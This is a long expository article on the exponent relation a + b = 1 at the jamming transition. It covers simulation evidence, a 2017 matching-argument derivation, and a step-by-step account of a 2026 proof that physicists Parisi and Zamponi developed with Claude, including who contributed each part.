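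Without a + b = 1, the formulas for α and θ would not produce the mechanical relation. In the simplified model at c = 0.5, for example, a = 0.38923 and b = 0.75, which give α = 0.519 and θ = 0.443, but 1/(2 + θ) is 0.409. A packing with these exponents would satisfy Wyart's inequality but would not be mechanically marginal, because it would have more near misses than stability requires.

### Why the sum remained an observation

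Comparing powers of y gives b but cannot give a. Finding a requires the solution for p₁ across the whole strip, and c depends on integrals over that solution.

Since b = (1 + c)/2, the identity a + b = 1 is the same as a = (1 − c)/2, which cannot hold for every c. In the simplified model, a(c) rises from 0.291 to 0.389 as c goes from 0.4 to 0.5, while (1 − c)/2 falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so the two curves cross just above c = 0.4. In the full equations they cross at c = 0.41574, exactly the value at which D = 2N. The eigenvalue problem does not involve D or N, and the condition D = 2N does not involve a. Parisi and Zamponi later wrote that the identity is compatible with both conditions but "not manifest in either".

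Charbonneau and colleagues wrote in the conclusions of their 2014 paper that the relation "holds within arbitrary numerical precision" but that they had not been able to prove it. They suspected that their approach, based on marginal stability in phase space, and the mechanical approach were "intimately related", and they listed making this connection more explicit as the first direction for further work.

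## Evidence and a partial derivation, 2014 to 2025

After 2014, physicists tested the predicted exponents in simulations and looked for a reason why a + b = 1. The simulations could show whether the exponents, and the relation between them, apply to packings in two or three dimensions. They were not precise enough to determine whether the sum is exactly 1 in the theory, because they measure an exponent to within about 1% at best, and the numerical solution of the equations had already given the sum to five digits.

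### Sorting the weak contacts

By 2014, published values of θ ranged from 0 to 0.42, and in three dimensions they depended on details of the simulation. Charbonneau and colleagues suspected that bucklers caused the disagreement. If packings are marginally stable, the mechanical arguments combined with the theoretical value α = 0.41269 give an exponent of 0.42311 for extended contacts and 1 − 2α = 0.17462 for localised ones. Both exponents should therefore appear when the two groups of contacts are measured separately.

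To make a packing, they scattered soft spheres at random at about twice the jamming density and let them push one another apart until the energy stopped falling. They then shrank all the spheres slightly and let them settle again, repeating these two steps until the overlaps had almost vanished. This produced about 100 packings of 16,384 spheres in three and four dimensions, 100 packings of 4,096 discs of two sizes in the plane, and a smaller set in five to eight dimensions. They kept only the packings with exactly the isostatic number of contacts. They calculated the forces in these from the geometry alone, because the tiny overlaps of weak contacts are hard to compute accurately.

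They identified bucklers by counting contacts. Forces on spheres with d + 1 contacts, the number typical of bucklers, went into one group and the remaining forces into another. In two, three and four dimensions, the exponent for weak forces was consistent with 0.17462 in the first group and 0.42311 in the second. Without this sorting, the apparent exponent rose with the dimension because bucklers became rarer, which explains much of the earlier scatter. In three dimensions, packings of 1,024 and 16,384 spheres gave the same result.

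The comparison of the data with lines of the predicted slopes is strong evidence that there are two groups of contacts with different exponents, but it cannot confirm the third digit of 0.423.

### The same equation in the perceptron

Silvio Franz and Parisi asked how far one can simplify a sphere packing without changing the exponents. In *The simplest model of jamming* (2015), they replaced the spheres with a single particle that moves on the surface of a sphere in N dimensions and has to keep a minimum distance from many fixed, randomly placed points. As the minimum distance grows, the particle runs out of room.

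This model is the perceptron in another form. The particle's coordinates are the weights, the fixed points are the training examples, and the minimum distance sets the threshold. Franz and Parisi applied the replica method and found the same three regions near jamming as in the theory of spheres. In the narrow strip around zero gap, the density obeys the same equation as p₁, with the same conditions at infinity, so the exponents are the same. Only the distributions of large gaps and strong forces differ.

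To find out which property of the model produces the power laws, they also changed the perceptron into a random linear programming problem, in which the weights can have any size and each condition has its own random offset. The solutions of this problem always form one connected region. At its jamming point the model is isostatic and its replicon vanishes, yet small gaps are no more common than slightly larger ones. Isostaticity is therefore not enough to produce the exponents, and the solutions must also break up into clusters.

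Later work found the exponents away from the jamming point as well. In the usual perceptron, the penalty for violating a condition grows as the square of the violation. *Critical jammed phase of the linear perceptron* (2019) describes simulations in which the penalty is proportional to the violation. The exponents were about 0.41 for gaps and 0.42 for forces, even far beyond the threshold, where many conditions are violated.

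### A measurement that missed the prediction

The perceptron is also easier to simulate than a packing, because it has no bucklers to remove and cannot crystallise. Kallus (2015), in *Scaling collapse at the jamming transition*, generated between 20,000 and 100,000 random perceptrons of each size, with 200 to 2,400 variables and four conditions per variable. An algorithm maximised the length of the vector of variables subject to the conditions, and stopped at a corner of the allowed region. At a corner, the number of conditions that are only just met equals the number of variables, so every result was isostatic.

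Kallus tracked the average smallest force and gap as the number of variables n increased, rather than fitting a slope to the data at a single size. Both averages should shrink as the same powers of n as in Wyart's argument. The measured exponents were θ = 0.451 ± 0.006 and α = 0.404 ± 0.004. The predicted θ differs from the measured value by more than four times the error margin, and the predicted α by about two times.

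The relation between the exponents held more closely than their expected values did. The product α·(2 + θ), which must be 1 if a + b = 1, is 0.404 × 2.451 = 0.990, with an uncertainty of about 0.010.

Kallus considered two explanations for the discrepancy. One was that the systems were too small, since fitting a slope to the largest size alone gave a different α of about 0.37. The largest sizes agreed somewhat better with the predictions, but the exponents did not clearly drift towards them as n grew. The other possibility was that the theory applies only approximately, because it averages over all solutions while the algorithm climbs to whichever corner it finds. Earlier simulations of spheres had also given a θ of about 0.44, so the deviation was not unique to the perceptron.

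### Packings of different sizes

*Finite-size effects in the microscopic critical properties of jammed configurations* (Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues, 2020) examined the effect of packing size. If an exponent is correct, the distributions from small and large packings should fall on a single curve when rescaled by the appropriate powers of the number of spheres. For each type of packing, the team made enough copies at every size to have about a million particles or more in total.

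In three dimensions, the team approached jamming from both sides, by compressing hard spheres until the spheres could no longer move and by shrinking overlapping soft spheres until the overlaps vanished. The two methods gave the same exponents. They then tested three other systems, in which the disorder has a different origin.

| Packing | Do weak extended forces follow θ = 0.42311? | Do small gaps follow α = 0.41269? |
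|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres in three dimensions | Yes | Yes |
| Discs of many sizes in the plane | Yes | Yes, with a logarithmic correction |
| Spheres with randomly shifted distances | Yes | Yes, after rescaling for size |
| Near-crystals with slightly unequal spheres | Yes, over a shorter range | No, the exponent is about 0.33 |

For equal spheres, the forces agreed with the prediction over at least three powers of ten and hardly depended on the size of the packing. The gaps depended strongly on size, but the curves for different sizes coincided over almost seven powers of ten once rescaled with the predicted α. This is a demanding test of the predicted exponent, but it does not provide an independent estimate with an error margin.

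In the third system, the computer calculates the distance between each pair of spheres as if one of them were displaced by a fixed random amount. Two neighbours of a sphere are then almost never neighbours of each other, as in infinite dimensions. This model should follow the theory most closely, but its gap distributions had the wrong slope at every size, and the predicted exponent appeared only after the rescaling. Charbonneau and colleagues attribute this to the possibility of every sphere interacting with every other, which makes the effects of size persist in much larger systems. Every condition in a perceptron involves all the variables, so the same slow convergence may explain Kallus's values.

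The near-crystals do not fit the theory, because their gap exponent of 0.33 is well below the 0.41 that Wyart's inequality requires. Charbonneau and colleagues point out that the derivation of the inequality implicitly treats particle positions as uncorrelated, which is wrong for a near-crystal. The theory's exponents therefore apply to disordered packings of frictionless spheres, not to every isostatic packing.

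It is still unclear why the predicted exponents hold so widely among disordered packings. Urbani (2024) notes in *Statistical physics of complex systems* that the theory describes an average over all solutions, while every simulation ends in a packing that depends on its algorithm. The derivation does not guarantee that this average and these packings have the same exponents, or that a result for infinite dimensions holds in two dimensions. As a starting point for an explanation, Urbani suggests that algorithms stop only in marginally stable states whose exponents stay the same when the problem changes slightly. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a calculation.

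### Deriving the sum from the over-compressed side

In 2017, Franz and colleagues, including Parisi, Urbani and Zamponi, three of the five physicists who had found the relation, derived a + b = 1 without solving the equations numerically. The 2014 calculation had approached jamming from low density, where all the conditions can be met. The 2017 group also solved the perceptron on the other side of the threshold, where some conditions must be violated. The relation follows from requiring the solutions on the two sides to match.

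Beyond the threshold, the perceptron behaves like a collection of soft spheres that have to overlap. Each violated condition adds an energy equal to half the square of the violation, and the system settles where the total energy is lowest. At a small temperature T, it fluctuates around this minimum. The typical squared distance Δ between two snapshots is χT, up to a constant factor, where χ measures how soft the system is. In the paper, Δ appears as 1 − q, where q is the similarity of two copies. As the system approaches jamming from this side, χ grows without limit, because solutions on the other side of the threshold can differ even at zero temperature.

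The clusters within clusters exist here too, and Δ also gives the squared distance between copies that share a cluster at a given level. Two different descriptions apply, depending on whether Δ is above or below a crossover value Δ*:

- For Δ much larger than Δ*, the copies are too far apart for the slight over-compression to matter. The density of gaps has the same form as at jamming, with the exponents a, b and c.
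- For Δ much smaller than Δ*, the density is smooth. It has a finite value P₀ at zero gap and hardly changes as Δ gets smaller.

As the system approaches jamming, Δ* shrinks to zero. The derivation estimates how χ grows with decreasing Δ* in two independent ways.

One estimate uses the density near zero gap. The equations contain a coefficient that sets the strength of the nonlinear terms relative to diffusion. It is about χP₀/√Δ in the smooth regime and about 1/Δ in the jamming regime. The two are equal at the crossover, so

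χ · P₀ · √Δ* ~ 1.

The jamming regime supplies P₀. The strip around zero gap has height y^a, and Δ falls as y^(−κ), so the height is Δ^(−a/κ). Since the density hardly changes below Δ*, P₀ is about Δ*^(−a/κ). Putting this into the condition above gives

χ ~ Δ*^(a/κ − 1/2).

The other estimate uses the pressure, which in the perceptron is the average violation. At the crossover, the peak of typical contacts has width y^(−c), or Δ*^((κ−1)/κ). This is the size of a typical violation before the system relaxes. Each violated condition then pushes back like a spring, which reduces the violation by a factor of 1 + χ, or about χ close to jamming. The pressure is therefore about Δ*^((κ−1)/κ)/χ. A separate calculation shows that the pressure is also proportional to 1/χ². Both can be true only if

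χ ~ Δ*^((1−κ)/κ).

The two estimates describe the same χ, so the powers of Δ* must be equal:

a/κ − 1/2 = (1 − κ)/κ.

Multiplying by κ gives a = 1 − κ/2. Since κ = 1 + c = 2b, this is a = 1 − b, or a + b = 1. With the numerical values from 2014, both powers are −0.29366.

The result looks simpler in terms of y*, the level at the crossover. In one estimate χ grows as y*^(b−a) and in the other as y*^c, so b − a = c. The 2026 proof also ends by showing that b − a − c is zero, but by a different argument.

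### Why the pressure is proportional to 1/χ²

Marginal stability enters the derivation through the relation between pressure and softness. The weights of the perceptron form a vector of fixed length. Franz and colleagues replace this constraint with a force of adjustable strength μ that keeps the length the same. An exact balance equation then sets μ, at zero temperature, equal to the average squared violation plus a term proportional to the average violation. Near jamming all violations are small, so their squares are negligible and μ is proportional to the pressure.

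The replica equations give a second expression, μ = 1/χ². Its derivation uses marginal stability in phase space, the condition that the replicon is zero. Without that condition, the pressure need not be proportional to 1/χ², and the two estimates of χ would not lead to a + b = 1.

The same condition implies that the number of contacts exceeds the isostatic number by a fraction of about 2/χ, so the excess is proportional to the square root of the pressure. Earlier simulations of soft spheres had found the same square-root law, so the relation has support from outside the replica theory.

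### How this differs from a direct proof

Franz and colleagues call their result "an independent proof" of the relation, but write in the same section that it would be nice to have "a more direct analytical proof". The equations for J and p₁, together with the condition D = 2N, already determine a, b and c at jamming, so a + b = 1 should follow from them without any analysis of the over-compressed side.

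The matching argument is also less rigorous than a proof from those equations. It compares powers, ignores constant factors, and assumes that the two regimes meet directly at a single scale. If a third regime lay between them, the density could change by a further power of Δ* across it, and the powers would no longer have to match. Physicists routinely use such arguments, and the numerical values leave little doubt about this one, but it does not mathematically rule out such a regime.

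The argument was made for the perceptron, but any relation between the perceptron's exponents also holds for spheres in infinite dimensions, because the two models have the same equations in the strip and the same condition for c.

In 2026, Parisi and Zamponi mentioned an unpublished numerical check in which p₁ was allowed to change sign once. The exponents still satisfied a + b = 1. A function that changes sign cannot be a density of gaps, so the matching argument's reasoning about pressure and typical contacts does not apply to it. This suggests that the identity has an algebraic origin that the matching argument does not explain.

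Other researchers knew the matching argument, and *Mean field theory of jamming of nonspherical particles* (2019) uses it to obtain the distribution of gaps near jamming. A direct derivation was still missing in 2024, when Urbani compared a to an exponent in Barenblatt's equation. This equation describes diffusion at a rate that depends on whether the concentration is rising or falling. There too, comparing powers gives the width of the spreading profile but not how fast its height decays.

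The preprint that Parisi and Zamponi released in June 2026 states that a + b = 1 "could not be proven" before, and it does not cite the 2017 paper. The statement is correct for a proof from the equations that define the exponents, but it omits the derivation that both of them had published in that paper.

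## How the proof emerged in conversation with Claude

The direct proof came at the end of a conversation with Claude that began with an attempt to reproduce the 2014 numbers. Physics World reports that Parisi suggested asking an AI model. The problem suited one because the conjecture was precise, the numerical answer was known, and only the proof was missing. Parisi and Zamponi chose Claude because they rated its coding and mathematical reasoning above those of similar models. In *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*, Lee (2026) quotes Zamponi as hoping for "some new understanding of the equations".

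Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's larger and more capable line of models, produced the proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, helped refine some minor steps.

The conversation contains 40 prompts. Parisi and Zamponi asked for a proof only at the end, and many of the earlier prompts concerned numerical work. Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* therefore overstates the effort needed for a publishable proof by counting all 40.

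Parisi and Zamponi summarize the exchange in two short paragraphs of their paper, and they deposited the full text of it in Zenodo, an open archive for research material. Zamponi told Physics World that when an AI sparks a new idea, its "thought processes" should be on the public record.

### Solving the equations again

Claude's first task was to study the equations for J and p₁ numerically and write a C++ program to solve them. Parisi and Zamponi wanted to verify a + b = 1 to high precision. Five matching digits made a coincidence unlikely, but if the sum had differed from 1 at the eighth digit, the identity would have been false.

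In their paper, Parisi and Zamponi do not name the method Claude's program used. If it found J by shooting, as the 2014 group did, it had to guess J's value and slope at one point, then correct them according to where the solution ended up.

A convenient starting point is t = 0, because the step function H makes J″ jump there, and a program that stepped across the jump without allowing for it would lose accuracy. With c = 0.41574, the jump is 2/c, or about 4.81. If the first guess is J(0) = 0.5 with a slope of −1.2, the equation gives J″ ≈ 2.70 just to the right of zero. Over a step of 0.01, the slope rises to about −1.173 and J falls to about 0.488. The program then recalculates J″ from these values and takes the next step. It works to the left of zero in the same way, starting with J″ ≈ −2.11.

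If the guess is slightly wrong, J follows the true solution for a while and then diverges from it. On the right, the error grows roughly as t^(1/b), or t^1.41. If J ends up too high there, the starting slope was too high, and if J ends up too low, it was too low. The program can therefore find the slope that works on the right for a given J(0) by repeatedly halving the range of possible slopes. The same procedure gives the slope that works on the left. These two slopes usually differ, so the program adjusts J(0) until they agree.

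The program only has to follow J over a short range of t, because the correct solution settles quickly. Parisi and Zamponi show that its distance from the limiting value shrinks as e^(−bt²/c) on the right and e^(−(b−c)t²/c) on the left. Ignoring slower factors, the distance is below 10⁻¹⁵ once t is above 4.5 or below −7, which is close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, about 16 digits.

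Finding J is only the innermost part of the calculation. The program also has to find a for each trial value of c and adjust c until D/N is 2. Getting ten decimal digits takes about 33 halvings of an interval. With plain halving at every stage, the program would try 33 values of c, each requiring about 1,100 runs to find J and another 33 to find a. The total is about 37,000 runs, a modest job for a compiled program, and faster search methods need far fewer.

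Errors pass from each stage to the next. In the simplified model from 2014, a rises almost as fast as c, and b always rises half as fast as c. If the full equations behave similarly, an error in c produces an error about one and a half times as large in a + b. To check the sum to ten digits, we therefore need slightly more than ten correct digits of c, which requires accurate solutions for J and p₁.

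Claude reproduced the 2014 values. Greater numerical precision could not explain why the sum is 1, but the calculations gave the physicists good reason to think that a proof existed. In the numerical results, f also stayed between 0 and 1, which matters for the proof.

### The request for a proof

Once the numbers agreed, Parisi asked Claude for an explanation. As Zamponi recalled to Physics World, the request was "If a + b = 1, can you prove why?" Claude answered with a derivation in LaTeX, the format most mathematicians and physicists use for their papers.

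Zamponi was travelling when Parisi sent him the file, and he read it on an aeroplane. He told Live Science that "it became immediately clear that the core idea was correct".

That idea was to multiply the equation for p₁ by the test function f(1 − f) and integrate over all t. After many terms cancel, the result is

c·(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)·K,

where K is the integral of p₁·f·(1 − f). The 2014 theory had already established D = 2N, which makes the left-hand side zero. So a + b must equal 1, unless K is zero.

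The argument is much easier to check than to find. The choice of f(1 − f) is the only step a reader could not have predicted. Everything after it is differentiation, substitution and integration by parts, which an expert can follow with pen and paper. Zamponi had helped derive both equations and knew them well, so he could plausibly have judged the central step during a flight.

Accounts of the draft's quality differ. Physics World mentions "minor mathematical errors", while Lee writes that the initial proof reportedly had a lot of errors. According to the press statement Lee quotes, the proof needed several rounds of verification and revision by the authors. In the paper, Parisi and Zamponi refer only to "some inconsistencies in an early version".

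It is also unclear who made the corrections. Parisi and Zamponi write that the model "corrected by itself" the inconsistencies they pointed out. Bucci (2026), in *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona*, an early account in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, attributes the corrections to Parisi and Zamponi. Bucci was summarising the preprint, so the preprint's own version deserves more weight.

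### The lower limit for f

Parisi and Zamponi write that the "only tricky point" in the proof is to verify that K is not zero. If K were zero, the identity would reduce to 0 = 0 whatever the value of a + b. Since p₁ is positive, K is positive as long as f stays between 0 and 1. The proof therefore had to show that f never rises above 1, which is easy, and never falls below 0, which is harder.

The final paper explains why the obvious argument fails to rule out negative values of f. The argument does show that f cannot rise above 1, because the curve would then have to bend downwards at its highest point, where the equation for f requires it to bend upwards. But at a lowest point below 0, the curve bends upwards and the equation also requires it to bend upwards, so there is no contradiction.

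Parisi and Zamponi had little reason to doubt the conclusion, because their numerical solution already showed f between 0 and 1. They could have cited that result in the proof, but they wanted a "self-consistent analytical proof", so they needed another way to establish the lower limit.

The published proof uses the flow equation of the 2014 theory, which describes how the penalty for overlapping spheres changes from the smallest clusters to larger ones. The equation for J is a simplified version that applies only close to jamming. The simplification discards the starting point of the flow, where the quantity that later becomes f is exactly 1 for overlapping spheres and 0 for separated ones. The flow keeps this quantity between 0 and 1, so f also stays in that range.

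### From the draft to the paper

When the argument was complete, Parisi and Zamponi asked Claude to write it out. They remark that it did so "in mathematical language", and the paper still has that form, with 13 numbered lemmas, propositions, theorems and remarks. This format is common in mathematics but unusual in this branch of physics. Sonnet 4.6 refined some minor steps, but the paper does not identify them.

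Parisi and Zamponi then checked and edited the draft to make it more accurate and easier to read. They removed parts they considered obscure and unnecessary for the proof. The published text therefore differs from what Claude wrote, and comparing the two requires the deposited conversations.

Bucci points out that a mathematical claim can be stated with increasing rigor, first informally, then technically, and finally in a formal language that lets a computer verify each line. Parisi and Zamponi checked their proof by reading it and do not report a computer-checked version. They also only sketch the argument that the flow keeps f between 0 and 1, and refer to textbooks for its standard parts.

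### Who did what

The table divides the work into its main components.

| Component | Who proposed it | Who carried it out | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations for J and p₁, and the condition D = 2N | The five physicists of the 2014 paper | The same five | Taken over from the 2014 paper |
| Numerical solution in C++ | Parisi and Zamponi | Claude Opus 4.7 | Parisi and Zamponi, against the 2014 values |
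| Test function f(1 − f) and the central identity | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Parisi and Zamponi |
| Argument that f stays between 0 and 1 | Claude Opus 4.7, going by the paper's general description | Claude Opus 4.7 | Parisi and Zamponi |
| Correction of inconsistencies in an early version | Parisi and Zamponi | Claude Opus 4.7, according to the paper | Parisi and Zamponi |
| Refinement of minor steps | Parisi and Zamponi | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Parisi and Zamponi |
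| Written proof | Parisi and Zamponi | Claude wrote the draft, and Parisi and Zamponi edited it | Parisi and Zamponi |

Parisi and Zamponi summarise the division of work by writing that Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself", with minimal supervision. Their description fits the central identity well. Zamponi told Physics World that the "core intuition" was the AI's, and no account of the conversation attributes the test function to either physicist.

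The statement is harder to assess for the rest of the proof. Parisi and Zamponi do not say in the paper which inconsistencies they pointed out, so it is unclear how much their remarks shaped the other steps.

The phrase "by itself" also leaves out the earlier part of the conversation. By the time Parisi asked for a proof, Claude had worked through the equations and written a program that solved them. Parisi also told Claude what result to prove, which the physicists had known for twelve years. A single conversation cannot show whether Claude would have found the test function without this preparation.

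## The central identity, step by step

Franz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it must in principle be possible to prove a + b = 1 directly from the equations that define the exponents. Claude's argument does this without solving the equations. It multiplies the equation for p₁ by a suitable function and integrates the product over all t, a standard way to get information from an equation whose solution has no formula.

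### A smaller equation that works the same way

The method is easiest to see in the equation

p″ + t·p′ + λ·p = 0,

where λ is an unknown number. Suppose we want a solution p(t) that dies away faster than 1/t in both directions, and we want to know what λ has to be. We can find out by integrating each term over all t.

The integral of p″ is the change in the slope p′ from the far left to the far right. The slope is zero at both ends, so this term contributes nothing. For the next term, the product rule gives (t·p)′ = p + t·p′. The integral of (t·p)′ is zero because t·p vanishes at both ends, so the integral of t·p′ must be minus the integral of p. This step is integration by parts. The last term gives λ times the integral of p, and the total is

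(λ − 1)·∫p dt = 0.

Either λ = 1 or the integral of p is zero. If p is a density, it is positive everywhere, so its integral cannot be zero and λ = 1. For example, the bell curve p = e^(−t²/2) satisfies the equation with λ = 1, because p′ = −t·p and p″ = (t² − 1)·p, which gives p″ + t·p′ = −p.

The exception occurs for the function t·e^(−t²/2), which solves the equation with λ = 2. Its negative left half cancels its positive right half, so its integral is zero. The relation then becomes 1 × 0 = 0, which does not determine λ.

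We can still get λ for this function if we multiply the equation by t before integrating. The p″ term again drops out, t²·p′ gives −2∫t·p dt, and the result is

(λ − 2)·∫t·p dt = 0.

For t·e^(−t²/2), the integral is now √(2π), or about 2.51, so λ must be 2. For the bell curve, the integral is zero, so this time we learn nothing about the bell curve. The factor t is a test function, which is a function we choose freely and multiply an equation by before integrating. Each test function gives one true relation, and the skill lies in choosing one that gives a useful relation.

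The equation for p₁ is harder because it contains the function J, which has no known formula, and because p₁ decays too slowly to have a finite integral.

### The starting equations

The 2014 theory supplies everything the proof needs. With b = (1 + c)/2, the correction J to the overlap penalty satisfies

(c/2)·J″ = (cH − b)·t·J′ + J − H + (c²/4)·(J′)²,

and the density p₁ in the strip around zero gap satisfies

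(c/2)·p₁″ = (a − cH)·p₁ + (b − cH)·t·p₁′ − (c²/2)·(p₁′J′ + p₁J″).

Marginal stability adds the condition D = 2N, where D = ∫p₁·(f′)² dt and N = ∫p₁·f²·(1 − f) dt. A further integral, K = ∫p₁·f·(1 − f) dt, appears only in the new proof.

### An equation for f

The function f = H + (c/2)·J″ is the curvature of the penalty inside the strip. It is 1 far on the contact side and 0 far on the gap side. The equation for J has (c/2)·J″ on the left and −H on the right, so moving H across gives f without any second derivative:

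f = J − (b − cH)·t·J′ + (c²/4)·(J′)².

H and J″ both jump at t = 0, but this form shows that f does not, because the only H left on the right-hand side is multiplied by t. For example, with c = 0.41574 and the trial values J(0) = 0.5 and J′(0) = −1.2, J″ is −2.106 just to the left of zero and 2.705 just to the right. This gives f = 1 − 0.20787 × 2.106 = 0.562 on the left and f = 0.20787 × 2.705 = 0.562 on the right. f′ is also continuous at t = 0.

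To get an equation for f alone, we differentiate twice. On either side of t = 0, H is a constant, so

f″ = J″ − (b − cH)·(2J″ + t·J‴) + (c²/2)·[(J″)² + J′J‴].

The definition of f allows us to replace J″ by (2/c)·(f − H) and J‴ by (2/c)·f′. After multiplying by c/2, we have

(c/2)·f″ = (1 − 2b + 2cH)·(f − H) + c·(f − H)² + (c²/2)·J′f′ − (b − cH)·t·f′.

Now b = (1 + c)/2 enters. It makes 1 − 2b equal to −c, so the terms without f′ become

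c·(2H − 1)·(f − H) + c·(f − H)² = c·(f − H)·(f + H − 1) = c·(f² − f + H − H²).

Since H is always 0 or 1, H² equals H and the last two terms cancel. What remains is c·(f² − f), or −c·f·(1 − f). The equation for f is therefore

(c/2)·f″ = −c·f·(1 − f) + (c²/2)·J′f′ − (b − cH)·t·f′.

With any other value of b, an extra term (1 + c − 2b)·(f − H) would survive and the proof would stop here.

Franz and colleagues had already written the perceptron's equations in a form that makes this calculation shorter. Their unknown function M is proportional to t·H + (c/2)·J′, and its slope is f when t is measured in suitable units. The equation for M contains no step function, and differentiating it once gives the equation for f.

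### Collecting the drift terms

The combination

v = (b − cH)·t − (c²/2)·J′

occurs in both equations. It describes a drift, a motion along the t axis whose speed depends on t. In terms of v, the equation for f is

(c/2)·f″ + v·f′ + c·f·(1 − f) = 0,

and the equation for p₁ is

(c/2)·p₁″ − (v·p₁)′ + (b − a)·p₁ = 0.

To check the equation for p₁, we expand (v·p₁)′. This produces a term (b − cH)·p₁, and its cH part cancels the cH part of (a − cH)·p₁. The derivative of H is zero except at t = 0, where H jumps, but the derivative is multiplied by t, so the jump contributes nothing.

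The first two terms in the equation for p₁ are derivatives. They move the density along the t axis without changing its total, so they integrate to zero if p₁ vanishes fast enough at the ends. The number b − a has the same role as λ − 1 in the small equation. If p₁ had a finite integral, integrating the equation would give a = b, which is false because a is about 0.29 and b is about 0.71.

The integral is infinite on both sides because p₁ grows as |t|^0.42 on the contact side and falls only as t^(−0.41) on the gap side, where its integral up to a large t grows as t^0.59. A usable test function has to suppress both tails.

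### Multiplying by a test function

Let ξ(t) be any smooth function that vanishes quickly at both ends. We multiply the equation for p₁ by ξ and integrate. Two integrations by parts move both derivatives in p₁″ onto ξ, and one moves the derivative in (v·p₁)′ and changes its sign. The result is

∫p₁·[(c/2)·ξ″ + v·ξ′ + (b − a)·ξ] dt = 0.

The relation now contains no derivative of p₁. It is true for every suitable ξ, but for most of them it contains v, which involves the unknown function J′. To eliminate v, we need a ξ whose derivatives cancel it.

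The equation for f provides one, because (c/2)·f″ + v·f′ has the same form as the first two terms in the brackets. We use the product f·(1 − f), which vanishes at both ends because f approaches 0 or 1 at each. We cannot use f itself, since it approaches 1 on the contact side, where p₁ grows.

It also decays quickly, as e^(−1.70t²) on the gap side and e^(−0.70t²) on the contact side, ignoring slower factors. At t = −5 the contact-side factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, while |t|^0.42 is only about 2. The integrals D, N and K are therefore finite, and the boundary terms from integration by parts are zero.

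### The two cancellations

The derivatives of the test function ξ = f·(1 − f) are

ξ′ = (1 − 2f)·f′ and ξ″ = (1 − 2f)·f″ − 2·(f′)².

We now insert the equation for f into (c/2)·ξ″ and write out v·ξ′:

(c/2)·ξ″ = (1 − 2f)·[−c·f·(1 − f) + (c²/2)·J′f′ − (b − cH)·t·f′] − c·(f′)²

v·ξ′ = (1 − 2f)·[−(c²/2)·J′f′ + (b − cH)·t·f′]

The J′f′ terms have opposite signs and cancel when we add the two lines. So do the t·f′ terms. These two cancellations remove J′, t and the step function from the calculation at once, leaving only f and its slope:

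(c/2)·ξ″ + v·ξ′ = −c·(1 − 2f)·f·(1 − f) − c·(f′)².

Multiplying out the first term on the right gives −c·f·(1 − f) + 2c·f²·(1 − f). We add (b − a)·f·(1 − f), multiply by p₁ and integrate. The three kinds of terms become K, N and D:

(b − a − c)·K + 2c·N − c·D = 0.

Moving N and D to the other side gives

c·(D − 2N) = (b − a − c)·K.

Finally, b = (1 + c)/2 means that c = 2b − 1, so b − a − c = b − a − 2b + 1 = 1 − a − b. The central identity is

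c·(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)·K.

### Where marginal stability enters

This derivation does not use the condition D = 2N. The identity holds for every c between 0 and 1, provided that a is a value for which the p₁ equation has a solution with the required power laws at both ends. The identity does not require p₁ to be positive, so it also covers solutions that change sign and explains why a + b stayed at 1 in the numerical check with such a solution, as long as K is not zero there.

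The sum a + b changes with c and passes through 1 at c = 0.41574. If K is positive, the identity implies that D/N is above 2 when a + b is below 1, and below 2 when a + b is above 1. The 2014 group adjusted c until D/N reached 2, so they were also adjusting a + b to 1 without knowing it.

Marginal stability sets D = 2N, which makes the left-hand side of the identity zero:

(1 − a − b)·K = 0.

This has the same form as (λ − 1)·∫p dt = 0, so either a + b = 1 or K = 0. K is positive if f stays between 0 and 1, which requires a separate argument.

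Live Science reports that the physicists were surprised to find the solution in the equations themselves, with no need for outside physical assumptions. The derivation supports this, since it does not use Wyart's mechanical argument.

### Why the test function is almost forced

The published proof goes directly to f·(1 − f). A slightly more general calculation shows how little choice there was. Suppose the test function is G(f), where G is any smooth function with G(0) = 0 and G(1) = 0, so that both tails of p₁ are suppressed. Writing G′ and G″ for the derivatives of G with respect to f, we have

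ξ′ = G′·f′ and ξ″ = G′·f″ + G″·(f′)².

Inserting the equation for f gives

(c/2)·ξ″ + v·ξ′ = G′·[(c/2)·f″ + v·f′] + (c/2)·G″·(f′)².

The bracket is equal to −c·f·(1 − f), so v disappears for every choice of G. Both cancellations are therefore a property of f, and one gets them with f³·(1 − f) or sin(πf) just as easily. The general relation is

∫p₁·[(c/2)·G″·(f′)² − c·G′·f·(1 − f) + (b − a)·G] dt = 0.

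The sum a + b is not 1 for most values of c, so a proof that a + b = 1 must use the condition that selects the right c, which is D = 2N. The integral D contains (f′)² with the same weight for every value of f. In the general relation, (f′)² has the weight (c/2)·G″, so we need G″ to be constant. Then G is a quadratic function of f, and the only quadratics that vanish at 0 and 1 are multiples of f·(1 − f).

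The table shows what happens with some other simple choices.

| G(f) | Zero at both ends? | What the relation contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | An infinite integral of p₁ |
| f | No, it is 1 on the contact side | An infinite integral of p₁·f |
| f² | No, it is 1 on the contact side | An infinite integral of p₁·f² |
| f·(1 − f) | Yes | Only D, N and K |
| f²·(1 − f) | Yes | D, N and two new integrals |

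For f²·(1 − f), the combination D − 2N does appear, and marginal stability removes it. What remains is

(b − a)·N = 3c·∫p₁·[f·(f′)² − f³·(1 − f)] dt.

This equation for b − a is correct, but the integral on the right is unknown until we solve for f and p₁. Combining several such relations does not help, because adding the relations for two functions G gives the relation for their sum, and that sum must still be a multiple of f·(1 − f) for only D, N and K to remain.

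The word "almost" is needed because a test function can depend on t in ways other than through f. One that also involved J or t directly could conceivably give the same result, but it would have to cancel v in some other way.

### Following the undecided pairs

The integral K measures how many pairs of spheres in the strip are not yet clearly contacts or gaps. A pair counts as a contact when f = 1 and as a gap when f = 0. The product f·(1 − f) is zero in both cases and largest, at 1/4, when f = 1/2, so only the pairs in between contribute to K.

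At level y of the clusters, the strip has height y^a and width y^(−b), so the number of undecided pairs is proportional to K·y^(a−b). This number falls as y grows because b is larger than a. Since c = 2b − 1, a + b = 1 is equivalent to b − a = c, which means that the number of undecided pairs falls as y^(−c). When y increases tenfold, about 38% of them remain.

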